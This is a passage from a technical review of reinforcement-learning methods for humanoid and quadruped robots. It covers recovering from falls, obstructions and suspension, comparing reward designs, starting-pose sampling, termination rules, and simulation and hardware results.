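Dong and colleagues then ran HAFO on a real G1. When they started the policy with the robot already hanging, the action-change value was 0.19 and the average arm error was 0.13 radians. When the robot worked while suspended, with an operator controlling its arms remotely, the values were 0.43 and 0.21 radians. The robot also cleaned windows while hanging from ropes, and in another demonstration it resumed walking after being lifted onto a raised platform.

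Only HAFO completed the full hardware sequence, in which the robot had to be lifted, work in the air, land and stand on both feet. According to Dong and colleagues, the baseline policy responded to the rope's normal swinging as if the robot were losing its balance, and its corrections caused violent oscillations. This supports Liv's explanation of the REK video more directly than the May footage does, because the researchers knew which policy was running. But they don't report how many attempts they made, so the success rate is unknown.

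HAFO also describes a version trained for the H1-2, a 70-kilogram humanoid. This version needed few changes to the settings and remained stable while suspended, but it was tested only in simulation. HAFO claims to be the first walking controller that runs stably and starts safely on a rope.

### Robots under tables and boards

*ROOF* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) separates practice from reward more clearly for pinned robots. It trained a G1 to stand up when a table, board or other object blocks the way. Trying to stand straight up can make the obstruction worse, so the robot may first have to crawl out or push the object aside.

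In the last stage of training, half of the simulated robots practised getting up on open ground. A quarter started under a plate that could move only up and down, and a quarter under a loose plate. The policy received only the usual body and joint readings, with no camera and no direct information about the plate.

Training paid the robot for making room. For each of its 29 collision shapes, the simulator calculated how far the shape would have to move to clear the plate, viewed from above:

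$$d_i=\min(o_{ix},o_{iy}),\qquad D=\sum_i d_i.$$

The values $o_{ix}$ and $o_{iy}$ are the distances to the plate's edge along the two horizontal axes. If a hand could clear the plate by moving 10 centimetres in one direction or 40 in the other, the hand adds 10 centimetres to $D$. The robot earned a reward when $D$ fell below its previous minimum in that episode, so it could not earn the same reward again by moving back and forth. Other terms rewarded the robot for keeping body parts clear of the plate and for moving its trunk away.

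Lu and colleagues then trained another version under the same plates without these geometric rewards, but kept the rewards for standing up and for getting completely clear of the plate. They tested each version in 512 attempts per type of plate, and counted an attempt as a success if the robot stood up within 20 seconds and stayed standing for 3 more.

| Training | Plate that only moves vertically | Loose plate |
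|---|---|---|
| With geometric rewards | 88.5% | 98.6% |
| Without geometric rewards | 18.9% | 83.0% |

Both versions trained from the same kinds of starting states, so a lack of pinned starts cannot explain the gap. A robot under the loose plate can tip it aside by pushing upwards, and so find the solution by accident. Under the other plate, the robot has to move sideways first, and without the geometric rewards it gets little credit until it is completely out.

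HoST, a get-up policy never trained with overhead obstacles, succeeded in 59.8 per cent of attempts under the vertically moving plate, three times the rate of the version that practised there without the geometric rewards. The two policies differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not prove that the practice did harm. It does show that a robot can practise in a difficult state many times and still handle it worse than a robot with a good general skill learned elsewhere.

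The motor in a pinned joint may keep pushing without moving anything, so Lu and colleagues added a penalty for sustained high torque in a joint that hardly moves. Without the penalty, in the worst 5 per cent of attempts, the most heavily loaded joint spent at least 21.3 of 23 seconds above 70 per cent of its torque limit while almost stationary. The penalty reduced that figure to 16 of the 23 seconds.

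With this policy, the real G1 stood up in all 20 attempts on open ground and in 95 of 150 under obstacles. It succeeded in 27 of 35 attempts under a table and 12 of 16 under an equipment case, but only 7 of 29 under a board combined with a ladder. An arm would pass between the ladder's rungs, and a rung would hook the forearm as the robot rose. The robot then either lifted the ladder with it or stalled with its shoulder and elbow trapped.

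Nothing in training could catch a limb this way. The policy had learned to cope with a plate above the body, and much of that ability carried over to tables and boxes, but not reliably to an arm held in place.

### Robots that people hold

There is even less evidence about robots being held by people. HAFO comes closest, testing a simulated robot with a steady force pulling on each hand. At 50 newtons per hand, the average arm error was 0.46 radians with force training and 1.36 without it. These forces disturb the robot but leave it free to move. A person gripping its leg may stop the joint completely, and neither HAFO nor ROOF tests that case.

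A video from the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing shows why such tests would be useful. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026) describes a humanoid that fell on its back and thrashed while several engineers tried to hold it down. Its remote-control connection had reportedly failed, which could explain why the operators struggled to stop it but not why its limbs kept moving. It is unclear from the report whether a learned policy was in control.

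To train for human contact, a developer could lock a simulated leg in place or pull on it with a spring. Deciding what to reward is harder. A robot that someone is carrying should probably keep still, one trapped under a shelf may need to push, and one that has caught a person's hand should yield.

A robot can earn HAFO's full reward for hanging still at its default joint angles and still be difficult to move by hand. In the G1 experiments with generated videos, the knee controller had a stiffness of 300 newton-metres per radian. If the policy holds its target angle constant, bending that knee by 0.2 radians takes a torque of 60 newton-metres. A person pushing on the shin 30 centimetres from the joint would need a force of 200 newtons, about the weight of a 20-kilogram load. To make the robot yield, the developer would have to reward low resistance or reduce the stiffness when someone takes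 hold of it.

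## Starting episodes from fallen poses

Lying on the floor is the easiest missing state to add to the training data, because gravity puts the robot there without a simulated rope or plate. It is also common in practice. He, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots*, point out that robots fell in 26 of the 46 trials at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition for disaster-response robots, and that 25 of those falls required human help.

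Developers who want a robot to get up by itself often train a separate recovery policy. Its training reverses the two rules that keep falls out of walking data. Episodes start with the robot on the ground instead of on its feet, and they don't end when its trunk touches the floor. On the real robot, the recovery policy runs after a fall, and the walking policy takes over again once the robot stands.

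### Ways to produce a fallen pose

If a robot is placed directly on the floor with random joint angles, an arm may start inside the ground or the trunk, and the simulator then pushes the overlapping parts apart. Most researchers therefore drop the robot from a small height instead.

Smith, Kew and colleagues (2021), in *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning*, dropped a simulated Unitree A1 quadruped from about half a metre. They drew its roll from −135 to 135 degrees, its pitch from −45 to 45 degrees and its heading from the full circle. The resulting tilt $\alpha$ follows from roll $\phi$ and pitch $\theta$:

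$$\cos\alpha=\cos\phi\,\cos\theta.$$

By this formula, about 28 per cent of the drops begin within Unitree's tilt limit of 0.8 radians, so training covers landing on the feet as well as getting up.

In *Learning to Recover*, Deng, Rossini and colleagues (2025) worked with quadrupeds that have a driven wheel at the end of each leg. They gave the robot a random orientation and random joint angles, then dropped it from 1.1 metres with all motor torques set to zero for two seconds. The robot landed in less than half a second, which left about 1.5 seconds for it to collapse and settle. The policy then had four seconds to get the robot up, and nothing ended the episode early.

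*FRASA* (Gaspard, Duclusaud and colleagues, 2024) keeps the motors on while dropping Sigmaban, a football-playing humanoid 70 centimetres tall. The simulator draws random joint angles and a random trunk pitch, releases the robot above the ground and holds the joints at those angles until the robot lies still. A robot with stiff joints can come to rest propped up on an arm, where a limp robot would collapse.

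Letting a dropped robot settle takes simulation time. He et al. dropped each robot half a metre and let it settle for ten seconds, longer than the eight-second motion that their policy has to learn. They did this once in advance and saved 20,000 face-up poses and 20,000 face-down poses. They used half of the poses for training and half for testing.

The robot's surroundings can vary too. *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) presents HoST, the get-up policy that Lu and colleagues later compared with their own under a plate. HoST's simulated robots start on flat ground, on a slope, against a leaning wall, or with the trunk on a platform 20 to 92 centimetres high. The wall and platform starts resemble a robot that has slumped against something or is sitting down.

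Developers can also choose the poses by hand, as in the nine-pose set of MELA, a quadruped controller. A short list ensures regular practice from every pose on it but omits the poses in between. As a compromise, the study of the small Bittle quadruped groups the robot's resting poses by how quickly it can get from one to another, so that a few poses can represent the rest.

Another method is to switch off a simulated robot's motors while it walks and save the pose it lands in. The fall begins with realistic speeds and joint angles, but it still differs from a fall in which the walking policy keeps moving the legs until impact.

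Some recovery set-ups keep some of the old termination conditions. FRASA ends an episode if the trunk pitches so far that the robot counts as upside down, or if the trunk pitches too fast. A humanoid lying on its front or back has a pitch of about 90 degrees, so the episode can continue, but the robot gets no practice at recovering from being balanced on its head.

### Why getting up is harder to learn

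A walking robot receives useful feedback almost at once, based on whether its speed matches the command. When a robot gets up, by contrast, its torso may have to tilt down for seconds before it can rise, as He and colleagues point out. If standing is six seconds away, the usual discounting reduces the reward for it to 5 per cent of its full value. A reward for height alone can even discourage the first movements, since they lower the body.

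Random exploration rarely gets a fallen robot to its feet, and in HoST, success depended heavily on the starting pose. When Huang and colleagues trained the robot without extra help, it learned to stand up only from the platform, where it started partly upright. Adding a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states helped somewhat, but the robot still never stood up from the wall or the slope.

A policy can also learn only a partial solution. Deng and colleagues' baseline rewarded the robot throughout the episode for keeping its joints near their standing angles. Most of its failures came from starts in which the front legs were already close to those angles. Moving those legs would have reduced the reward, so the robot tried to lift itself with its hind legs and got stuck.

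Their remedy was to make this reward grow with the cube of the time $t$ since the start of the episode:

$$w(t)\propto t^{3}.$$

A bent leg after one second counts one eighth as much as after two seconds, and one sixty-fourth as much as at the end. The robot can therefore fold and swing its legs early on, while training still favours finishing in the right pose. With this weighting, the success rate in 2,048 simulated starts rose from 96.4 to 99.1 per cent, reducing failures from about 74 to 18.

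Mixing different starting poses in training can reduce performance. Huang and colleagues found this when they trained HoST on face-up and face-down starts together. The two starts involve very different movements, and face-down starts needed stricter limits on the hips to prevent violent motion. He and colleagues avoided this problem by training one policy to roll a face-down robot onto its back and another to get up from there.

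Violent movements can earn high scores as well. In simulation, He and colleagues trained a Unitree G1 humanoid with rewards designed for animated characters. The robot got up from 99.0 per cent of face-down poses, compared with 92.1 per cent for their own method, but its commands were about 30 times as jittery and it kept jumping after it had stood up. An attempt counted as a success if the robot's head was at least 1.1 metres high at the end, so the jumping did not lower its score.

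Similarly, one policy trained with FRASA got the real Sigmaban up with a highly dynamic motion, but Gaspard and colleagues rejected it because of the stress and probable wear on the robot.

### Easier starts and temporary help

One way to make success less rare is to begin some episodes near the goal. FRASA draws its starts from a mixture,

$$\rho=p_s\,\rho_{\text{stand}}+(1-p_s)\,\rho_{\text{fallen}},$$

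where $p_s$ is the share of episodes that begin close to the standing pose. These episodes earn large rewards from the outset, which helps in the same way as the mid-air starts for DeepMimic's backflip. He and colleagues also mix standing poses into the first part of their training.

FRASA's learning algorithm also helps because, unlike PPO, it stores up to a million samples and reuses them. The longest training run collected only 575,000 samples, so every successful attempt remained available for reuse until the end. Training took between 13 and 37 minutes on a desktop computer.

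In HoST, the simulator initially pulls the robot's base upward with 200 newtons, or 58 per cent of the 35-kilogram robot's weight. It does this only while the trunk is nearly vertical, so the robot has to sit up by itself first. Each time the robot reaches the target head height at the end of an episode, the force drops by 20 newtons, until it reaches zero. Unlike the pull of HAFO's virtual rope, this force must be gone before the policy is used on a real robot.

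Rewards can follow the same order as the movement. Smith and colleagues first rewarded the A1 only for rolling right side up, then added a reward for the standing pose once it was upright. An earlier recovery controller had used two separate policies for these steps. HoST uses the height of the base to divide the movement into righting the body (below 45 centimetres), rising (45 to 65 centimetres) and standing.

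HoST also sorts its rewards into four groups, for the task, movement style, smoothness and behaviour after standing up, and trains a separate critic for each. It puts the four advantages on a common scale before adding them, which keeps one group from dominating the others. With the same rewards but only one critic, the robot never stood up on any of the four terrains.

HumanUP, a method from He and colleagues, splits training into two stages. In the first, the robot starts from one standard lying pose, with simplified collision shapes and only weak penalties for rough movement. It finds a way to get up in less than a second, which would be unsafe on a real robot. The software then slows this motion to eight seconds, and a second policy learns to follow it from varied starting poses and on varied ground, with strict penalties and accurate collision shapes.

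Slowing a motion eightfold divides its speeds by 8 and its accelerations by 64. But gravity stays the same, so a robot cannot copy in slow motion any part that relied on momentum. This may explain why training failed to converge with a tenfold slowdown. A fourfold slowdown led to high torques and joint speeds.

When He and colleagues trained the robot in a single stage, with all the penalties and variations from the start, it did not learn to get up.

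### Limits on speed and torque

HoST restricts how far each command can move a joint. Its target angle is

$$q^{*}=q+\beta a,\qquad -1\le a\le 1,$$

where $q$ is the joint's current angle, $a$ the network's output and $\beta$ the limit. The spring term of the controller can then demand at most $K_p\beta$. With the simulated hip stiffness of 150 newton-metres per radian, that is 150 newton-metres at $\beta=1$ and 37.5 at $\beta=0.25$.

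Training starts at $\beta=1$. Each success that reduces the helping force also lowers $\beta$ by 0.02, down to a minimum of 0.25. When the force reaches zero, $\beta$ is still 0.8, so the policy learns to get up without help while it can still make strong movements, and has to become gentler afterwards.

Without the limit, the simulated robot still learned to stand up, but it hit the ground hard and bounced. Its joint movements on flat ground scored 9.5 for jerkiness, compared with 2.9 for the full method. The case for lowering the limit gradually is weaker, because a version with $\beta$ fixed at 0.25 from the start also performed well. However, Huang and colleagues considered that version's movements less natural and found that it used more energy when disturbed.

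### Tests on real humanoids

Research on learning to stand up goes back to a 1998 study of a simple two-joint robot that moved in a plane, according to He et al. In 2024, FRASA applied learning to the 7.5-kilogram Sigmaban robot. In 20 trials per position, the robot was ready to walk after an average of 2.1 seconds when it started on its front and 2.7 seconds when it started on its back. The hand-designed routine of a team that had won its league at the 2023 RoboCup took 3.2 and 5.1 seconds.

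HoST and HumanUP applied learned recovery to the much larger G1 in February 2025. Huang and colleagues tested HoST in four real settings that matched the simulated terrains and compared it with a version trained without a smoothness penalty on large changes in the network's output between neighbouring states.

| Setting | HoST | Without the smoothness rule |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
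| Platform | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Wall | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Slope | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Twenty successes in 20 trials is a strong result for a first demonstration, but the sample is small. A policy with a 14 per cent failure rate would still have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in all 20.

Using HoST, the robot stood up in two of three attempts with a 12-kilogram load, about twice the mass of its trunk. It succeeded in all three attempts when the software randomly cut the motor torque 15 per cent of the time, but failed in all three at 20 per cent. Outdoors, it sometimes collided with its surroundings while rising from a seat, because the policy receives only body and joint readings, with no camera images.

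He et al. tested HumanUP on more difficult terrain: concrete, brick, stone tiles, muddy grass, a grassy slope and snow. With HumanUP, the G1 robot got up from its back in 78.3 per cent of attempts, compared with 41.7 per cent using the controller supplied with the robot. It rolled from front to back in 98.3 per cent of attempts. If the two steps are independent, a robot that falls on its face would get up about 77 per cent of the time.

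The supplied controller replays a fixed motion that pushes the body up with the arms, which could get caught between bumps on brick and tiles. HumanUP relies more on the stronger leg motors and takes about 6 seconds instead of 11. HumanUP's failures came from unstable foot placement on the slope and slipping in the snow.

The simulated tests show what the varied starting poses contributed:

| Task | HumanUP | Trained from one pose | Trained with simplified collision shapes |
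|---|---|---|---|
| Getting up from the back | 95.3% | 65.4% | 94.0% |
| Rolling from front to back | 94.4% | 37.3% | 87.7% |
| Getting up from the front | 92.1% | 30.3% | 89.6% |

Training from a single starting pose cut success on the last task by two thirds, even though the first stage had already produced a workable motion. The policy needed training from many starting poses to perform that motion reliably.

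The last column shows that a high success rate in simulation may not carry over to a real robot. The version trained with simplified collision shapes had a 94.0 per cent success rate in a simulation with accurate shapes, but failed all five attempts on a real flat floor. He and colleagues suspect that the contacts it had learned to rely on did not match the real ones. A walking policy touches the ground mainly with its feet, but a get-up policy may push with an elbow, a hip or the back, so errors in the shapes of those parts matter more for getting up.

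Later work, such as Lu and colleagues' ROOF, moved on to robots trapped under obstacles.

### One get-up policy for seven robots

A recovery policy normally works for one robot body. *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies* (Spraggett, 2025) adapted FRASA to train a single policy for seven small humanoids, from 48 to 81 centimetres tall. Each episode started with one of the robots lying down, its trunk orientation and joint angles shifted by up to 90 degrees. The policy controlled only the joints that all seven robots have and received no information about which robot it was moving.

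In the main test, Spraggett trained a policy on six of the seven robots and tried it on the seventh, leaving out each robot in turn. Each robot had ten training runs and 100 attempts per run, all in simulation. Success averaged 72 per cent on a robot called Wolfgang, but only between 17 and 42 per cent on the other six. The study's headline figure of 86 per cent also comes from Wolfgang, after training on a selected group of four robots.

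The choice of robots mattered more than their number. Training on three very different bodies, with no intermediate ones, gave at most 16 per cent on unfamiliar robots. Groups with similar, overlapping bodies did better.

Shared training helped most with NUGUS, the tallest robot. A policy trained on NUGUS alone mostly failed to get up, and the shared policy did 61 percentage points better. On Wolfgang and another robot, the shared policy did about 20 points worse than policies trained on each robot alone. A workable motion learned on one robot can evidently guide the search on another, much as an easier starting pose does.

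Spraggett's termination rules follow FRASA's and end an episode when the trunk pitches beyond 135 degrees or rotates faster than 25 degrees a second. The speed limit is probably a misprint. The study shows one of its robots rising from lying to upright in about two seconds, which requires an average of 45 degrees a second, so the robot would break this rule every time it got up.

### Sampled poses and real falls

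Researchers measured most of these success rates on poses they had generated themselves. HumanUP's simulated test used 20,000 poses that were not used in training, but they came from the same dropping procedure as the training poses. Deng and colleagues also tested on random starts of the kind used in training. Such tests can show that a policy has not merely memorised its starting poses, but not whether the test poses resemble those after a real fall.

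The possible error depends on how much the two sets differ. Let $\rho$ be the distribution of generated poses, $\nu$ the distribution of states after real falls, and $F_\rho$ and $F_\nu$ the failure rates of the same recovery policy on each. Then

$$F_\nu\;\le\;F_\rho\,\max_s\frac{\nu(s)}{\rho(s)}.$$

Deng and colleagues' policy failed in 0.9 per cent of generated starts. If real falls produced some of the difficult poses ten times as often as the generator does, the failure rate could reach 9 per cent. The measured rate sets no upper limit on failures from poses that the generator never produces, as with Kakade and Langford's theorem.

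A robot dropped and left for ten seconds lies still, while one that has just tripped may still be rolling. The tripped robot's joints are wherever the walking policy last moved them, and it may have landed against a chair or on a step. Its sensor readings can also differ. Deng and colleagues' policy uses the body's linear velocity, which is hard to estimate when the feet are off the ground. They added noise to this reading in training, but tested the policy only in simulation.

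FRASA offers some evidence from actual falls. Gaspard and colleagues let a 0.9-kilogram pendulum strike the standing Sigmaban robot ten times for each strength and direction. After the hardest blows, the robot was stable again within 2.4 seconds when hit from the front and 2.3 seconds from behind, about half the time the hand-designed routine needed. The policy was already running when the pendulum hit, so the robot could use its arms during the fall.

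These tests covered only falls forwards and backwards. FRASA moves the left and right joints together and varies only the pitch of the trunk at the start, so its training does not include sideways falls. Gaspard and colleagues argue that Sigmaban's shape makes it roll onto its front or back anyway, but this may not hold for other robots.

Smith and colleagues' A1 fell while it was learning to walk in the real world, on a lawn, carpet, a doormat and memory foam. The recovery policy put it back on its feet after each failed attempt. The policy had trained only on random drops in simulation, yet it worked on all these surfaces without further training. Random drops can therefore be good enough for a small quadruped that can roll over and jump up, but the result may not carry over to a humanoid, which has to balance a higher body on two feet.

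*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) measures recovery from states that a learning policy reaches by itself. In its simulations, one policy learns to run. Whenever the robot's height or tilt leaves a permitted range, a fixed recovery policy takes over and steers the robot back to an upright pose. The recovery policy was trained beforehand from widely randomised starting states.

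On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, 8.7 per cent of these interventions ended in a fall. That was more than 40 times the rate on HalfCheetah, a simpler robot that moves only in a plane. Widely randomising the starting states did not guarantee reliable recovery in use. But Daneshmand and colleagues attribute Ant's failures to a strong penalty on large commands and to the harder task of balancing in three dimensions, not to the choice of starting states. The interventions also begin before the robot has fallen, so they test whether it can catch itself, not whether it can get up.

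Using a separate recovery policy can also mean that the running policy learns little about dangerous states. In SafeExplorer, the running policy chooses no actions while the recovery policy is in control, so the algorithm leaves those steps out of the running policy's policy-gradient update. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore train the running policy to imitate the recovery actions, but only from interventions that succeeded. On Ant, the complete method had 43 times fewer falls during training than standard PPO.

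A developer could measure the gap directly by letting a walking policy fall thousands of times in simulation, saving the state after each impact, and running the same recovery policy from both the saved states and the generated poses. Training episodes could also start from the saved states, but the developer would need to replace them regularly, because a walking policy that learns to avoid common stumbles will fall in other ways.

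## One policy for walking and getting up

A robot with separate walking and recovery policies needs a rule for choosing between them. The simplest rule starts the recovery policy when the trunk drops below a set height. With a single threshold, a robot swaying near it could switch between the two policies several times a second. A separate, higher threshold for returning to the walking policy prevents this.

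The handover is harder to get right. A robot that has just pushed itself up may have one foot turned inwards and its trunk still moving. If such states were rare in the walking policy's training data, the robot may fall again.

Another gap occurs during the fall, because the walking policy stays in control until the trunk crosses the threshold. Yang, Yuan and colleagues estimate in *Multi-expert learning of adaptive legged locomotion* (2020) that a robot typically falls within a second of losing its balance and has 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to prevent the fall. At 50 control steps a second, the policy can issue 10 to 25 commands in that time.

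With separate policies, a developer can retrain the recovery policy without changing the walking policy, so adding recovery cannot make ordinary walking worse. An operator can also leave recovery switched off. A single policy avoids the handover, but one network has to learn both tasks.

### Blending eight networks

Yang and colleagues built a controller between these two designs. MELA, the quadruped controller with the nine-pose set of starting positions, contains eight expert networks and a ninth network, the gate, which decides how much each expert counts. At every control step, the software averages the experts' parameters and runs the resulting network:

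$$\theta(s)=\sum_{n=1}^{8}\alpha_n(s)\,\theta_n.$$

Here $\theta_n$ stands for all the parameters of expert $n$, and $\alpha_n(s)$ is the gate's weight for that expert in state $s$. Because the weights can change gradually, the robot can go from recovery to trotting without a sudden change of controller.

Yang and colleagues first trained one policy for fall recovery and another for trotting, and copied the two policies' parameters into the eight experts. They then trained the experts and the gate together on a task that required the robot to follow a moving target. The experts specialised during this stage, with one becoming dominant when the robot rolled off its back, for example, and another when it turned left. Using more than eight experts lengthened training without improving performance.

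MELA replaces a hand-written switch with a learned, gradual one, but its gate still separates walking from recovery to some extent. When Yang and colleagues mapped the gate's outputs, they found one group of clusters for locomotion and another for fall recovery.

Yang and colleagues tested the controller on Jueying, a 40-kilogram quadruped. In one indoor trial, the robot tripped three times in a row while chasing a target and recovered each time without help. It took about half a second to restore its posture and another 0.4 seconds to resume trotting. Outdoors, it got up and trotted on after someone knocked it down on a grassy slope. The researchers call these proof-of-concept experiments, so the results show that the design can work but don't measure how often it fails.

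### Ending episodes by chance

More recent work trains a single network for both tasks. *Stubborn* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) trains a Unitree G1 to follow recorded human motions and to get back up when it falls. The robot's own failures supplied the falls, so no collection of fallen poses was needed. This avoids the mismatch between generated poses and the states that real falls produce.

Stubborn limits the tracking error to 0.25 metres for the height of the trunk and 90 degrees for its orientation. Instead of ending the episode at once, each control step beyond a limit ends it only with a small probability $p$. If the robot stays beyond the limit, the chance that the episode lasts more than $k$ steps is

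$$P(T>k)=(1-p)^k,$$

and the average number of steps is

$$\mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{1}{p}.$$

This is a geometric distribution, the same one that describes how many times a person must roll a die before a six appears. Yang and colleagues wanted the average to match the time a robot needs to recover, which they set at 4 seconds. Their policy runs at 50 steps a second, so

$$p=\frac{1}{50\times4}=0.005.$$

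The time varies widely around that average. Half of the robots that stay beyond the limit get less than 2.8 seconds, 37 per cent get more than 4 seconds, and 10 per cent get more than 9. Once both errors are back within their limits, the rule no longer applies.

With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 4 seconds ahead normally counts for 13 per cent of an immediate one. If the robot spends those 4 seconds beyond the limit, the risk of termination reduces this to 5 per cent. The robot still has a weak incentive to get up, whereas an ordinary tracking rule would leave it none. CaT scales down future rewards in a similar way.

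Stubborn has no separate reward for getting up. Its reward compares the robot's joints and body with the recording, so when the recording shows a person standing, a fallen robot can get a higher reward by standing up.

### Testing the probabilistic rule

Yang and colleagues compared three rules on a single dance clip. They disturbed the simulated robot 40 times at 5 metres per second, ten times in each of four directions. A trial counted as a success if the robot was tracking the dance again within 20 seconds. The table gives the results for a strict and a looser limit on the tracking error.

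| Rule beyond the error limit | Strict limit (0.15 m) | Looser limit (0.25 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Episode ends with probability 0.005 per step | 90% | 100% |
| Episode ends after 200 consecutive steps | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| No probabilistic termination | 55% | 62.5% |

Both rules that allow extra time did much better than the version without it. They differ by only three trials at the strict limit and one at the looser limit, which is too little to favour either. The test also counts recoveries from a stumble, so the success rates do not measure how often the robot got up from the ground.

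In some simulations, the fixed 200-step window led the robot to stand still during a difficult passage of the recording and rejoin the dance afterwards. It could do this without ending the episode as long as it returned within the limits in time. The probabilistic rule discourages this because spending 2 seconds beyond a limit ends the episode 39 per cent of the time.

Yang and colleagues also trained a version with $p=0$, in which episodes ended only at the time limit. The average error in body position rose from 49 to 56 millimetres. The robot seemed to favour easy, stable movements over difficult parts of the recording. Similarly, when Peng and colleagues removed early termination, their animated characters mimed a backflip on the floor.

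Probabilities of 0.01 and 0.05 gave tracking accuracy close to the default's, even though 0.05 allows an average of only 0.4 seconds beyond the limit. The comparison covered only tracking, so a recovery test would better show whether the 4-second average matters. Yang and colleagues also demonstrated fall recovery on a real G1 but did not report success rates.

### Different rewards for upright and fallen robots

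A robot that follows velocity commands has no recorded motion to copy when it is on the ground, so in *ReLoco*, Fu, Hu and colleagues (2026) give it different rewards depending on its posture. They trained one policy for Tiangong 3.0, a humanoid that is 1.70 metres tall and weighs 64.5 kilograms.

Half of the simulated robots start at random points in get-up recordings, in poses from fallen to nearly upright. The other half start from a library of both walking and getting-up motions. Pushes every 15 to 20 seconds, which can change a robot's forward speed by up to 5 metres per second, add falls that begin while the robot is moving.

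The simulator treats the robot as upright if its torso is at least 0.9 metres high and tilts by no more than about 46 degrees. An upright robot earns rewards for following its velocity command and loses reward for touching anything with a body part other than its feet. In any other posture, these terms stop and the robot earns a reward for the height $h$ of its torso:

$$r_{\text{height}}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(h-1.261)^2}{0.25}\right).$$

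This reward is 0.01 at 0.2 metres and 0.43 at 0.8 metres. The robot can push itself up with its elbows without a contact penalty. Penalties for torque and abrupt commands apply in both postures.

The robot also gets a style reward for movements that resemble the recordings. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the robot's movements from recorded ones, and this reward is higher when the two are hard to tell apart. The discriminator has one output for walking and another for getting up, and the robot's posture determines which one is used.

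Fu and colleagues put the advantages for upright and fallen states on a common scale, so that neither task dominates the updates. HoST does much the same for its groups of rewards.

Four versions were tested in simulation, with 1,250 attempts each at getting up and at recovering from a push. The get-up test began with the robot lying still. In the push test, the robot had to fall, stand up and then follow its velocity command again.

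| Version | Walking speed error (m/s) | Getting up | Recovery after a push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.127 | 96.80% | 96.96% |
| One discriminator output for both tasks | 0.149 | 90.16% | 93.36% |
| Recordings pooled, no posture information | 0.860 | 94.64% | 92.32% |
| No style reward | 0.072 | 0% | 8.24% |

The last version never got up in the first test, even though it still had the reward for raising the torso and the posture-dependent task rewards. It walked the most accurately of the four. With pooled recordings, the robot got up reliably, but its walking speed was far from the commanded speed. Each row comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

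On the real robot, Fu and colleagues recorded every kick:

| Activity | Kicks | No fall | Fell and recovered | Hardware protection triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 47 | 5 | 34 | 8 |
| Walking | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Running | 11 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

The robot recovered from all 38 falls that left the policy running, and it resumed its commanded movement after the four falls that happened while it was walking or running. This count is stronger hardware evidence than an unspecified number of successful demonstrations. But the nine kicks that triggered hardware protection may have been among the hardest, so the recovery rate for all falls could be lower.

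### From standing up to walking away

In ReLoco, the reward changes abruptly when the torso crosses a threshold. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *UniReLo*, change it gradually. Their simulator calculates a progress value $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and blends a reward for rising with one for following commands:

$$R_{\text{task}}=(1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{rise}}+\alpha\,R_{\text{command}}.$$

Progress depends on height and is lower if the centre of mass lies outside the area between the feet, the feet slip or the robot drifts downhill. A fully upright robot can therefore still receive part of the reward for recovery.

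The same value, $\alpha$, shifts the weight between three discriminators, which score one, five and ten frames of movement respectively. The single-frame discriminator has the most weight early in recovery, and the ten-frame discriminator has the most during walking. At $\alpha=0.5$, the five-frame discriminator has two thirds of the weight and the other two have one sixth each.

Training also favours fallen poses whose difficulty depends on the ground. For example, a pose is likely to appear more often if the robot almost always recovers from it on a flat floor but often fails on a slope. When Xu and colleagues chose poses and terrains uniformly instead, the success rate fell by 24 percentage points on a 15-degree slope and by less than 6 points on flat ground.

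On flat ground, a simulated G1 recovered in 92 per cent of attempts with HoST, 91 per cent with FIRM and 90 per cent with HumanUP. On a 15-degree slope, these rates fell to 53, 40 and 15 per cent, while UniReLo succeeded in 89 per cent of attempts. With the other three recovery methods, the robot typically failed by getting nearly upright and then sliding or drifting downhill.

The results show that a robot can reach standing height without being ready to walk. They don't establish that one policy is better than two, because UniReLo trained on the types of terrain used in the test, while the other methods kept their original training procedures.

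Xu and colleagues also tested an abrupt version, in which only one discriminator counted at any time. In this test the robot had to get up and then walk at 0.25 metres per second. Averaged over three starting postures, the abrupt version succeeded 97 per cent of the time on flat ground and 76 per cent on the 15-degree slope, compared with 98 and 89 per cent for the gradual one. In a trial of the abrupt version on real hardware, the robot repeatedly returned to recovery movements after standing up, and eventually fell.

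This is only indirect evidence against switching between policies. The discriminators are used only during training, so the robot runs a single network in both versions. The test shows that an abrupt training signal can produce an unstable policy. To compare the two designs directly, a developer would have to train separate walking and recovery policies with the same resources and run them with a carefully tuned switch. Neither ReLoco nor Stubborn includes this comparison.

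On the real G1, the gradual version recovered and walked on flat ground, gravel, grass and slopes of 10 and 15 degrees. Its training had included all of these except grass.

### Fast recovery in a martial-arts policy

Lei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *KungfuAthleteBot*, trained a G1 to follow movements from videos of martial artists. They started each episode in a pose from the recording with probability $p$, and otherwise with the robot on the ground. They do not give the value of $p$.

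When the robot's shoulders are too far above or below their height in the recording, an extra reward penalises the height difference, the wrong body orientation and sliding across the floor before standing. The robot then has 3 seconds to get back within its tracking limits. In every other case, exceeding a limit ends the episode at once.

The window is fixed, like the one that let Stubborn's robot skip difficult passages. But the extra time depends on shoulder height, so a robot that stood still during an upright kick would probably not get it.

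When Lei and colleagues started the robot from fallen poses without the extra time, every episode ended after one step. With the 3 extra seconds but without the mixture of standing and fallen starts, episodes lasted about 150 steps, and the robot neither stood up nor followed the motion. With the complete method, the robot learned to do both.

In tests by Lei and colleagues, the robot stood up in 0.69 seconds on average, compared with 2.06 seconds for HoST and 6.71 for HumanUP. The real G1 also recovered from lying on its front, back and side, and from twisted positions. They caution that a faster recovery is not always better, because aggressive movement increases wear on the motors and the risk to people nearby.

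### One network with a stand-up command

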